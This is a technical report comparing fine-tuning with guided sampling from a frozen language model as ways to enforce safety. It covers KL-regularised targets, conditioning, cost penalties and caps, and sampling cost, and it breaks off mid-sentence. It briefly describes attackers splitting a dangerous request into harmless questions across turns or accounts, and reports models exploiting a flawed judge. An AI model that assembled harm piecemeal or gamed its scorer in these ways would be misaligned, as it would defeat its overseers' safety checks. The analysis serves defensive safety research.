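# Can guided sampling from a frozen language model replace fine-tuning for safety?

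## What fine-tuning and guided sampling each change

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A developer can try to make its answers safer in two broad ways. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second is guided sampling, which leaves the weights fixed and changes how answers are sampled from the model, for instance by drawing several, scoring them and keeping only those that pass. A model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen, whether it is a raw pretrained model or one that its developer has already fine-tuned. In one idealised setting, both methods have the same target distribution of answers, which gives a common standard for comparing them.

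### Generating and scoring answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and any answer text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "I" comes first with probability 0.6, and "cannot" follows "I" with probability 0.5, then 30% of answers begin with "I cannot". The next-token probabilities therefore define a distribution over complete answers. For a fixed prompt, p(y) is the probability that the frozen model gives to answer y.

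Further training can change this distribution a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only pretraining, outputs George W. Bush's name followed by what looks like stray text from web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, outputs his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

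To shift the distribution towards safer answers, a developer needs a way to score them. A reward model is a network that maps a prompt and an answer to a single number, with higher numbers for better answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, so that it learns to score the preferred answer higher. This training uses only the difference between the two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A cost model has the same form but measures harm, so a higher number is worse. In this report, "safety scorer" means a reward model, a cost model, or a simple classifier that labels an answer safe or unsafe. All three are proxies for true safety, which nobody can check on every answer.

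### Two measures of distance

The comparison also needs a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over answers drawn from q:

KL(q ‖ p) = average under q of log( q(y) / p(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If p refuses a request half the time and q refuses it 90% of the time, KL(q ‖ p) is about 0.37 nats, while reversing the order gives KL(p ‖ q) of about 0.51 nats. KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if q can produce an answer that p cannot.

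Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the refusal example it is 0.4. It is more convenient than KL divergence for a safety claim because "the answer is unsafe" is an event. If a sampler is within 0.01 total variation of a distribution that produces unsafe answers one time in a thousand, the sampler produces them at most eleven times in a thousand. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

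### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to fine-tune a language model against a reward model. In the basic form Lambert describes, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the model generate answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe from around the time of ChatGPT's release, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

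That last step maximises the following objective, where r(y) is the reward and p is the model as it stood when the step began:

J(q) = average of r(y) under q − beta × KL(q ‖ p)

The positive number beta sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from p. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a training program can apply this penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the program applies the KL penalty at each token and gives the reward at the end of the answer.

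Without the KL term, the best q would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward function would produce it. Whether collapse is a fault depends on the purpose. If one answer really is best and the scorer can identify it, always giving that answer is hard to object to. But scorers are imperfect, and the KL term also keeps q near the region where the reward model had training data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. That benefit doesn't seem to me to depend on whether collapse is a fault.

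For positive beta, the optimum has a simple form. Define the target distribution

t(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

The factor exp(r(y)/beta) is the tilt. The normalising constant Z is the average of the tilt under p, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log t(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/beta − log Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(q ‖ t) gives

KL(q ‖ t) = KL(q ‖ p) − (average of r(y) under q)/beta + log Z

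and multiplying by beta and rearranging gives

J(q) = beta log Z − beta × KL(q ‖ t)

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals t. So t is the unique optimum, with value beta log Z. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues give this proof in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and note that earlier work on RLHF had mentioned the optimum without deriving it.

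To see what the tilt does, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a safe and useful one (probability 0.3, reward 2), a refusal (0.2, reward 1) and a harmful one (0.5, reward 0). With beta at 1, the target gives them probabilities of about 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15. With beta at 0.5, it gives about 0.89, 0.08 and 0.03. The harmful answer becomes rarer as beta falls but remains possible, and a developer who wants to eliminate it needs a tilt of exactly zero for that answer. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under p, whatever the value of beta.

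### The Bayesian reading

The formula for t has the shape of Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that this is the right way to understand it. The frozen model is the prior, the tilt is the evidence from the reward, and t is the posterior. They take rewards that are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. (Any reward with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this condition without changing t, since a constant added to every reward cancels when we divide by Z.) Suppose r(y) is the log-probability that answer y is inoffensive, and beta is 1. Then Z is the probability that a random answer from the frozen model is inoffensive, and t is the frozen model's distribution conditional on the answer being inoffensive.

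On this reading, RLHF is a form of variational inference. It searches the distributions that the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. Statisticians also approach this problem with sampling methods, which draw from the posterior without fitting a model to it. The simplest version for language models is rejection sampling, in which a program draws answers from the frozen model until one is acceptable.

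The mathematics mainly separates the problem of choosing a target distribution from that of producing samples from it. A developer may sample perfectly from a target that permits harm, or choose the right target but fail to sample from it accurately. Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on practical settings such as beta, and that it does not yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

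### One target, two ways to approximate it

Fine-tuning computes an approximation to t in advance and stores it in the weights, so each later request takes no more computation than ordinary generation. Guided sampling leaves the weights unchanged and uses the frozen model and the scorer to approximate t separately for each request, which takes extra computation every time.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the two problems for a fixed prompt, using the identity above to grade any method on the same scale. A method whose answers follow q falls short of the optimum by exactly beta × KL(q ‖ t), whether q comes from new weights or from a sampler.

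Fine-tuning and guided sampling have different sources of error, however. With fine-tuning, there may be no setting of the weights that represents t, so even perfect training would leave a gap. Rejection sampling avoids this limit and, with an exact scorer, samples exactly from t, but it may take impractically long if the frozen model rarely produces the answers that are likely under t. Faster samplers steer token by token, which requires estimating how a partial answer will turn out, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the output.

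### Where the identity fails

All of this concerns the exact optimum of one objective, and a good deal of actual fine-tuning departs from it.

Some recent methods omit the KL term to allow larger changes, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. With a graded reward, the optimum is then the collapsed distribution. With a reward of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, every distribution over safe answers is equally good, and which one results depends on the course of training. Two findings suggest that training may still end near the sampler's target. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that an ideal update under such a reward preserves the relative probabilities of the successful answers, which would lead to the frozen model conditioned on success. Shenfeld,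 Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, find that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions close in KL to the starting point, and the closest all-safe distribution is that same conditioned model. But Huang and colleagues also show how sampling noise can build up over many updates and reduce diversity, so real training drifts from this target.

A KL term with a very small beta satisfies the identity but makes the target t extreme. *ARMOR* (2026) puts the standard range at 0.1 or below, and GX-Chen and colleagues discuss values as low as 0.001. At 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two answers by about 22,000, so t can put nearly all its probability on a single answer. Evidence on the term's practical effect is mixed. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales reinforcement learning to a trillion parameters, removing the term made output diversity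 collapse and the reward crash. Yet *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models exploited a flawed judge in much the same way at KL weights from 0 to 0.1. The term may well stabilise training without making a bad scorer safe to optimise against.

Developers can also stop training early, once the model has moved a certain distance from p. This limits the distance, but the stopped model need not have the exponential form of t. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats early stopping as an implicit KL penalty but expresses doubt that the formal Bayesian result applies to it.

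A further gap arises because all prompts share one set of weights. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) gives a separate optimum for each prompt, with its own Z, but training adjusts the weights to improve an average over many prompts. By the identity, the loss from imperfect training is beta times the average of KL(q ‖ t) over the training prompts. A large error on a rare kind of prompt therefore adds little to this loss, and an error on a prompt outside the training set adds nothing. This matters for safety because people who attack models look for unusual prompts. Guided sampling works on the prompt at hand, but this helps only if the scorer is reliable on that prompt.

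The training algorithm can also change the target distribution. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1-Zero model, rescales each reward against those of other answers to the same prompt. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO settles on a distribution that is not the exponential tilt, partly because of this rescaling and partly because its penalty acts like KL(p ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p). Changing both features restores the RLHF optimum. Matrenok and colleagues examine a milder variation, an objective that rewards at least one success in k attempts. Its optimum is still an exponential tilt, but with a different effective beta for each prompt.

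Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on demonstrations, has a different target. It minimises KL(d ‖ q), where d is the distribution of the example answers and is not defined in terms of p or a reward. Unless the examples are sampled from t, the trained model can end up far from t. Shenfeld and colleagues find that it can also end up arbitrarily far from the starting model. This is sometimes an advantage, because demonstrations can teach answers that the frozen model would almost never produce.

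Developers now combine these methods. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that use supervised training, extensive reinforcement learning and distillation from several specialised models into one. A deployed model is therefore unlikely to be the exact optimum of any single KL-regularised objective, and a sampler that reproduced such an optimum perfectly could still do better or worse than the deployed model.

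Whether guided sampling can replace fine-tuning for safety is thus partly a mathematical question and partly one of measurement. To enforce a constraint this way, a developer must first write it as a target distribution and check that the frozen model can reach it. The developer must then estimate how partial answers are likely to end, draw the samples, and control the errors that build up over long answers. After that, the developer can work out what the procedure guarantees and how much of that still holds if the scorer is faulty. The remaining questions are how measured results compare with those of fine-tuned models and what resources the method needs, including those for training the sampler's behaviour into the weights after all.

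## Writing the safety constraint as a target distribution

A developer can write "be safe" as a target distribution in three main ways: condition the frozen model on a set of safe answers, penalise each answer y according to the cost c(y) that the safety scorer assigns it, or cap the average cost. The three targets differ in how much harm they still allow and how they affect helpful answers.

For a given prompt, the frozen model p might give a helpful safe answer with probability 0.60, a refusal with probability 0.10 and an unsafe answer with probability 0.30. We assume for now that the scorer labels all three correctly.

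### Conditioning on a safe set

Conditioning uses a tilt of 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones. The normalising constant Z is 0.7, so the target assigns probability 0.857 to the helpful answer, 0.143 to the refusal and exactly 0 to the unsafe answer. The two safe answers keep their ratio of six to one. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) treats preserving such ratios as the property that separates true conditioning from other ways of making every output comply.

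Compliance alone is a weak requirement. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, a model that always returns the same acceptable answer satisfies it. They therefore look for the distribution that always complies and lies closest to p in KL divergence, which is the conditioned model. The proof is short. On safe answers log t(y) = log p(y) − log Z, so any distribution q that produces only safe answers satisfies

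KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ t) − log Z

The right-hand side is smallest when q equals t, where its value is −log 0.7, or 0.357 nats. Always refusing is just as safe but gives a value of 2.30 nats.

Conditioning on safety removes unsafe answers but keeps the frozen model's relative proportions of safe ones, whether or not they are helpful. On a prompt where p gives a helpful safe answer 1% of the time, a refusal 10% and an unsafe answer 89%, the conditioned model refuses 91% of the time. A developer who wants more helpful answers can multiply the tilt by exp(r(y)/beta), where r is a reward for helpfulness. In the main example, setting beta to 0.5 and giving the helpful answer a reward of 1 and the refusal a reward of 0 changes the target to 97.8% helpful answers and 2.2% refusals, still with no unsafe answers.

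Kim and colleagues note that standard fine-tuning cannot reach this exact zero, because it never gives any token a probability of zero. It can make an unsafe answer very rare but not impossible. They also prove that there are conditioned distributions that no polynomial-time next-token model can represent. The proof assumes P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Rejection sampling avoids both limits.

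### Penalising cost

A penalty tilts the distribution by multiplying each answer's probability by exp(−c(y)/beta). If c(y) is 1 for the unsafe answer and 0 for the others, a beta of 0.5 multiplies the unsafe answer's probability by 0.135 before renormalising, and 5.5% of answers remain unsafe. Lowering beta to 0.2 reduces that share to 0.29%, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero.

In exchange, a penalty lets the developer grade harm by severity. Conditioning treats a mildly insulting reply and working instructions for a weapon alike if both exceed the harm threshold. Under a penalty, an answer with a harm score of 3 loses three times as much log-probability as an answer with a score of 1, and a borderline answer loses only a little.

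The weakness appears once a reward for helpfulness enters the same exponent. The tilt becomes exp((r(y) − lambda c(y))/beta), where lambda is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Suppose a helpfulness model scores the refusal 0, the helpful safe answer 1 and the unsafe answer 2, because the unsafe answer contains exactly what the user asked for. With lambda at 1 and beta at 0.5, the target is unsafe 33% of the time, slightly more often than the frozen model. Lowering beta doesn't help, because the unsafe answer and the helpful safe one have the same net score and so keep their ratio of one to two at every beta. The developer has to raise lambda, but the penalty doesn't determine how far.

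### Capping expected cost

A cap sets the maximum average cost, and the size of the penalty needed to meet it must then be worked out. The problem is to maximise the RLHF objective J(q), the average reward minus beta × KL(q ‖ p), over distributions q whose average cost is at most a budget b. Safe RLHF, a fine-tuning method from 2023, made this form common.

The usual tool is the Lagrangian, which adds any unspent budget to the objective at a price lambda, a number that is zero or positive:

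L(q, lambda) = J(q) + lambda × (b − average of c(y) under q)

If q respects the cap, the bracket is not negative, so L is at least J. For a fixed lambda, L is also just the RLHF objective with reward r − lambda c, plus the constant lambda b. Its maximum therefore has the familiar form

t_lambda(y) = p(y) exp((r(y) − lambda c(y))/beta) / Z(lambda)

with the value

g(lambda) = beta log Z(lambda) + lambda b

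So g(lambda) is an upper bound on what any distribution can achieve within the cap, whatever lambda is. The dual problem is to find the lambda that makes this bound lowest. Its derivatives show why that is easy:

g′(lambda) = b − average of c(y) under t_lambda

g″(lambda) = (variance of c(y) under t_lambda) / beta

A variance is never negative, so g is convex and the average cost never increases with lambda. If the cost is within budget at lambda = 0, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, the developer raises lambda until the average cost equals b. The bracket in L is then zero, so t_lambda reaches its own upper bound and is optimal. The developer therefore only has to search for one number, instead of searching over all distributions over answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, find this number by binary search, using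 the frozen model's answers to a small set of calibration prompts.

With no reward and a cap of 1%, exp(−lambda/beta) must be 0.0236 in the example, so lambda/beta is about 3.75. Lambda is then 1.87 at a beta of 0.5 and 0.75 at a beta of 0.2. Adding the rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with beta at 0.5, raises the ratio to 5.88, because a larger reward for harm requires a larger penalty to keep harm at the 1% cap.

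| Target (no reward) | Helpful and safe | Refusal | Unsafe | KL from frozen model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Unit penalty, beta 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 0.191 |
| 1% cap | 0.849 | 0.141 | 0.010 | 0.309 |
| Unit penalty, beta 0.2 | 0.855 | 0.142 | 0.003 | 0.339 |
| Conditioning | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.357 |

On this prompt, removing the last 1% of unsafe answers adds only about 0.05 nats of KL divergence from the frozen model, compared with meeting the cap. The standard guarantee that the dual solves the original problem doesn't cover a cap of exactly zero, because it requires some distribution to fall strictly below the cap. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to expect the usual method to fail for strict constraints in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.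 In the three-answer example the failure is mild, because the target still approaches the conditioned model as lambda grows without limit.

The method extends to several constraints, such as one for toxicity and one for privacy, each with its own multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the dual stays convex. Huang, Li and colleagues fit the multipliers from stored scores before training, then fine-tune once on the combined reward. The same multipliers would define the target for a sampler.

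A cap needs a scorer with a meaningful zero. Adding 5 to the cost of every answer to a prompt leaves the penalty target unchanged but can push answers above a cap. Cost models that learn only from comparisons have an arbitrary zero. The cost model that Peng and colleagues describe also learns from safe and unsafe labels, which place the border between the two at zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that the comparisons can outweigh those labels, and gives a toy example in which five answers are enough to get a safe one scored as unsafe. Huang, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by stating each cap as a margin of improvement over the starting model, so any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels out.

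### When the cap is an average over prompts

So far the cap has applied to a single prompt. In practice, the methods above average the cost over many prompts and use one lambda for all of them, which weakens the constraint considerably.

If costs can be negative, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average, which Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. In their example, the answers to two prompts cost −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is under a cap of zero, yet the second answer is unsafe. This also happened in their experiments, where one model had an average cost below the threshold while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under the average cap did not improve its safety. They replace c with max(c, 0) so that an especially safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. A sampler's tilt can use the same replacement.

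That does not fix the second problem, which is that prompts differ in difficulty. A unit penalty multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by exp(−lambda/beta), whatever those odds were. When lambda/beta is 3.75, the factor is 0.0236, which lowers the rate of unsafe answers on the example prompt from 30% to 1%. On a prompt where the frozen model is unsafe 99.9% of the time, the odds fall from 999 to 1 to about 23.5 to 1, so 96% of answers are still unsafe.

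The average may hide this. Suppose 1% of prompts are of that bad kind, and on the other 99% the frozen model gives an unsafe answer once in a thousand. A ratio of only 2.3 then meets a 1% cap on the average, but the bad prompts still get unsafe answers 99% of the time. If an attacker knows which prompts these are, the average is useless as a measure of protection.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the general point with a two-valued construction. Harm is slightly above some threshold on a fraction of cases and zero on the rest, so the mean stays within its limit as long as the fraction times the threshold is below that limit. Here, a 1% cap on the average rate of unsafe answers allows nearly 2% of prompts to have unsafe answers more than half the time. Markov's inequality shows that this share can't exceed 2%, so the cap gives some information, though not much about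 any one prompt.

Developers limit the average cost largely because fine-tuning makes it difficult to enforce a limit on every answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original constraint would have to hold for every possible answer, which is hard to achieve with a neural network, so earlier work relaxed it to a constraint on expected cost.

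### Constraints on each prompt

Some recent fine-tuning methods try to recover the stricter constraint. Peng and colleagues penalise only the unsafe answers in each training batch and optimise the safe ones for helpfulness. On the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B, the cost model scored 96.1% of answers as safe with their method and 90.6% with Safe RLHF, although the average costs were close (−13.85 and −12.50). The same cost model had guided the training, which inflates both percentages. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated 72.0% and 51.2% of the answers safe, so their method still did better than Safe RLHF, but both rates were much lower.

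*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) gives every training example its own multiplier. The probability of refusing must exceed a threshold for an unsafe prompt and stay below a threshold for a harmless one. Over the worst 5% of test cases, the average constraint value was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when training capped only the average over examples, and the model also stayed closer in KL to its helpful starting point. It refused every unsafe test prompt and lost 5% on a helpfulness benchmark, while models trained with an average cap lost 9% at the same refusal rate. In a separate passage-ranking task, neither a tighter average cap nor a larger fixed penalty reduced the largest violations much. That result counts against *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which also objects that an adjustable multiplier secures safety only on average, but proposes a fixed penalty instead.

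Per-example multipliers probably do better on both counts because a single multiplier is too small for hard prompts and too large for easy ones. The 99.9% prompt needs a ratio of about 11.5 to reach 1%. Applied everywhere, that ratio would also cut a borderline answer with a cost of 0.1 to a third of its weight relative to a harmless one, even on prompts that pose no danger.

Entesari and Fazlyab compromise with a chance constraint, which limits the fraction of safety examples that get worse by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, at most 5% of examples may lose more than 0.1 nats of log-probability on the desired safe reply. This limits how often failures occur, but Hounie and colleagues object that violations within the allowed fraction can be arbitrarily large. Their relaxation lets each example exceed its limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the excess.

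All these methods enforce the constraint on training examples, whereas a sampler can enforce it on each prompt it receives. Conditioning does this automatically, so the 30% prompt and the 99.9% prompt both end at zero. For a cap, the developer can search for a separate lambda for each prompt, but this requires drawing enough answers to estimate the average cost.

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses a simpler per-prompt rule. It collects a finite set of candidate answers, adds a standard refusal, and measures each candidate's helpfulness and risk relative to that refusal. A linear program then chooses the most helpful mixture of candidates that keeps total extra risk under a cap, falling back on the refusal if necessary. Including the refusal ensures that an acceptable answer is always available, which conditioning cannot guarantee if the frozen model has no safe answer to give.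 But the rule has no KL term, so its output is not a tilt of the frozen model in the sense of the previous section. The cap also still constrains an average over the candidates for one prompt, because it applies to the mixture.

### Constraints on proportions of answers

Some requirements apply to a model's answers as a whole. A developer may want half of a model's invented biographies to be about women, which no single biography can satisfy or violate. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, call such requirements distributional and requirements on every answer pointwise. They write both as averages. For example, a pointwise requirement sets the average of "this text is about sport" to 1, and a distributional one sets the average of "this text mentions a woman" to 0.5. Among all distributions with the required averages, they choose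 the one closest to p in KL divergence.

The solution is again an exponential tilt, with one coefficient for each feature. If every constraint is pointwise, the tilt reduces to conditioning. The coefficients can have either sign because the averages must equal their targets exactly. To find the coefficients, Khalifa and colleagues draw one large sample from p, reweight it under trial values, and adjust those values until the weighted averages match the targets.

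This helps guard against excessive refusal. In the three-answer example, conditioning raised refusals from 10% to 14.3%. A developer can instead require no unsafe answers and exactly 10% refusals. The target is then 0.90 help and 0.10 refusal, which multiplies the refusal's tilt by two thirds. Its KL divergence from the frozen model is 0.365 nats, only slightly more than the 0.357 for conditioning alone.

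The experiments also show that fine-tuning can fall short of a well-specified target. Khalifa and colleagues started with a version of GPT-2 that wrote about women in 7.4% of its biographies. They set a target of 50% and fine-tuned the model towards the tilted distribution, which raised the share to about 36%. When they required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The target distributions closely matched these requirements, so most of the shortfall came from the training.

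Their model took no prompt. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) extends the approach to models that take one by defining a separate target, with its own Z, for each prompt. The developer must then decide whether a proportion should hold for each prompt or on average across prompts, and an average can hide the same kind of imbalance as before.

### Harm that no single answer contains

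Every target so far depends on a score for one complete answer, but some harms arise only from several answers together. A user can split a dangerous request into ten ordinary questions about chemistry or equipment, get a harmless answer to each, and combine the answers. If every answer has a harm score of 0, then conditioning, penalties and caps all leave the frozen model's distribution unchanged.

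Scoring the whole conversation is an obvious repair, but it requires a model of the user because the frozen model supplies only its own turns. The target would be a tilt of p over those turns, but Z would also depend on what the user writes next. An attacker will not behave like the user model's average user. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh consider only a finite set of answers, partly because open dialogue adds an unbounded choice of responses and complicated dynamics between turns.

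A more modest option is to score each answer in the context of the conversation so far. The scorer can then detect an answer that completes a dangerous set of information, but the user already has the other pieces. Scoring earlier answers by where the conversation might lead would catch more, but it would also block many innocent questions about chemistry.

Even when each unsafe answer is recognisable by itself, a limit per answer allows a higher risk over a whole conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 20 answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. A developer who wants to limit the risk per conversation must therefore set a lower cap per answer. If a user spreads the questions over several accounts, the scorer never receives them together, so the developer has to look for the pattern across accounts.

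## Checking whether the frozen model can reach the target

Guided sampling can only reweight answers that the frozen model proposes, so after writing a target distribution, a developer must check whether the model can reach it. "Reach" can mean that the model gives safe answers a probability above zero, that a program can find one in a practical number of draws, or that the model has the knowledge and skill to compose one. A probability above zero guarantees very little about the other two.

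### Non-zero probability

A language model computes next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Since an exponential is never zero, the model gives positive probability to every finite answer that the generation rules allow, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* These answers form the support of the model's distribution. For every prompt, the support includes refusals, sonnets and random strings of characters, so by this standard almost any model can reach almost any target.

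An answer can have a probability of exactly zero when the sampling program truncates the distribution. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95 and discards the rest. Suppose one first token has probability 0.96 and every refusal begins with a different token. The program then never refuses, however many answers it draws. A developer who samples this way should treat the truncated model as the frozen model, since no tilt can restore answers that truncation has removed. If truncation removes every safe answer, the normalising constant Z is zero and the conditioned target does not exist.

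### The cost of rare safe answers

Rejection sampling needs 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability of a safe answer. If Z is one in a million, the average request would need a million draws, and about 5% of requests would need more than three million. With answers of 500 tokens, the average request would use half a billion tokens.

KL divergence makes this distance look small. For the conditioned target, KL(t ‖ p) is −log Z, which is only 13.8 nats when Z is one in a million. Each additional 2.3 nats multiplies the number of draws needed by ten.

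Answer-level coverage is the largest value of t(y)/p(y) over all complete answers. A large value means that the frozen model gives some answer a much lower probability than the target does. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the running time of rejection sampling grows in proportion to this value. Under conditioning, every safe answer has the same ratio, 1/Z, so the coverage is also 1/Z. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that an average form of the ratio also limits how good an answer any sampling method can return when the scorer is imperfect.

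Softening the target helps little when the frozen model is almost always unsafe. On a prompt where it is unsafe 99.9% of the time, conditioning has a coverage of 1,000. A cap that allows 1% unsafe answers lowers the coverage to 990, and one that allows 50% lowers it to 500.

### Token-level coverage

A program that steers during generation may avoid most of this cost. Token-level coverage is the largest ratio of target probability to frozen-model probability for a single next token, given the text so far. (The definition also works for short blocks of tokens.)

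Suppose the model writes strings of 50 binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is the string of all ones. Answer-level coverage is 2^50, or about 10^15. Token-level coverage is only 2, because the target gives each next 1 a probability of 1 and the model gives it 0.5. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example with all zeros. Rejection sampling takes 50 × 2^50 token draws on average. If a perfect checker can tell whether each partial string can still lead to the target, the program redraws only the wrong digits and needs about 100 token draws.

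The two measures are linked. Let h(s) be the probability that the frozen model ends safely after writing the partial answer s. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned model's probability for a next token is

t(next | s) = p(next | s) × h(s + next) / h(s)

Along any safe answer, h rises from Z at the start to 1 at the end, so the ratios between successive values multiply to exactly 1/Z. This total correction is fixed, but the number of proposals needed depends on how it is spread over the tokens. If 1/Z is about a million and is spread as a factor of two at each of twenty tokens, a sampler with perfect look-ahead needs about two proposals per token. If the whole factor falls on one token, perhaps the first word of a refusal, the sampler needs about a million proposals there. A developer who can read the model's probabilities can instead compute the look-ahead value for every possible next token and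 reweight them all directly, an option Rohatgi and colleagues mention for small vocabularies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this takes 100,000 evaluations at that step, which is a lot of computation but has a fixed limit.

All of this assumes that someone can compute h. Botta and colleagues show that this can be the hard part, using the knapsack problem of finding which weights in a set of whole numbers add up to a given total. A string of binary digits encodes a choice of weights, and a model that writes random digits gives every string positive probability. Token-level coverage is at most 2, and checking a finished string is easy. But producing a valid string is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Low token-level coverage therefore means that sampling would take little compute with good guidance, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can supply that guidance.

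In their other example, the difficulty lies in the model, which writes random digits and then picks a last digit that breaks the constraint, except after one secret string. Any algorithm needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the model on average, where D is the length, because shorter queries reveal nothing about the secret. Botta and colleagues think real models may pose a similar problem, since their behaviour on long, unlikely text is hard to predict without testing it.

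Most safety constraints are easier than these constructions, because a refusal is short and nearly any chat model can write one. Writing an answer that is both safe and useful is harder. If a user asks whether two medicines are dangerous together and the model lacks that information, the correct answer has positive probability only as one guess among many. The sampler can find it only if the scorer can identify the correct guess. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

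### What fine-tuning can add

The exact optimum of the RLHF objective has the same support as the frozen model, since it multiplies each probability by a positive number. It can still greatly change which answers are likely to be sampled. If an answer has probability one in a million under the frozen model, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else, then with a beta of 0.05 the optimum multiplies the answer's odds by e^20, about 485 million, raising its probability to 99.8%.

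Wu and colleagues also conclude that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the chance of at least one success in any number of draws can't fall, because the tilt raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If a trained model can no longer produce correct answers that its starting model could, the loss comes from the training procedure rather than the target, and an exact sampler would avoid it.

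Reinforcement learning must also find a successful answer before it can reinforce it. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, their relative rewards are all zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the prompt then contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. With groups of 16 and a success rate of one in a million, about one group in 62,000 contains a success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that reinforcement learning, like sampling, often needs good coverage by the starting model.

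Training has an advantage in this search because all prompts share the same weights, so a skill the model learns on easier prompts can raise its success rate on harder ones. A sampler with a fixed scorer starts over with each request. Training on demonstrations helps even more, because they supply the answer and the model doesn't have to find it.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

How much of this happens in practice has been in dispute since Yue and colleagues published their results. The experiments mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an answer earns 1 if it passes an automatic check, such as matching a known result in mathematics, and 0 otherwise. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes. With k in the hundreds, pass@k approximates what a sampler with a perfect checker could achieve. To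 estimate it for one problem, Yue and colleagues draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes one of them:

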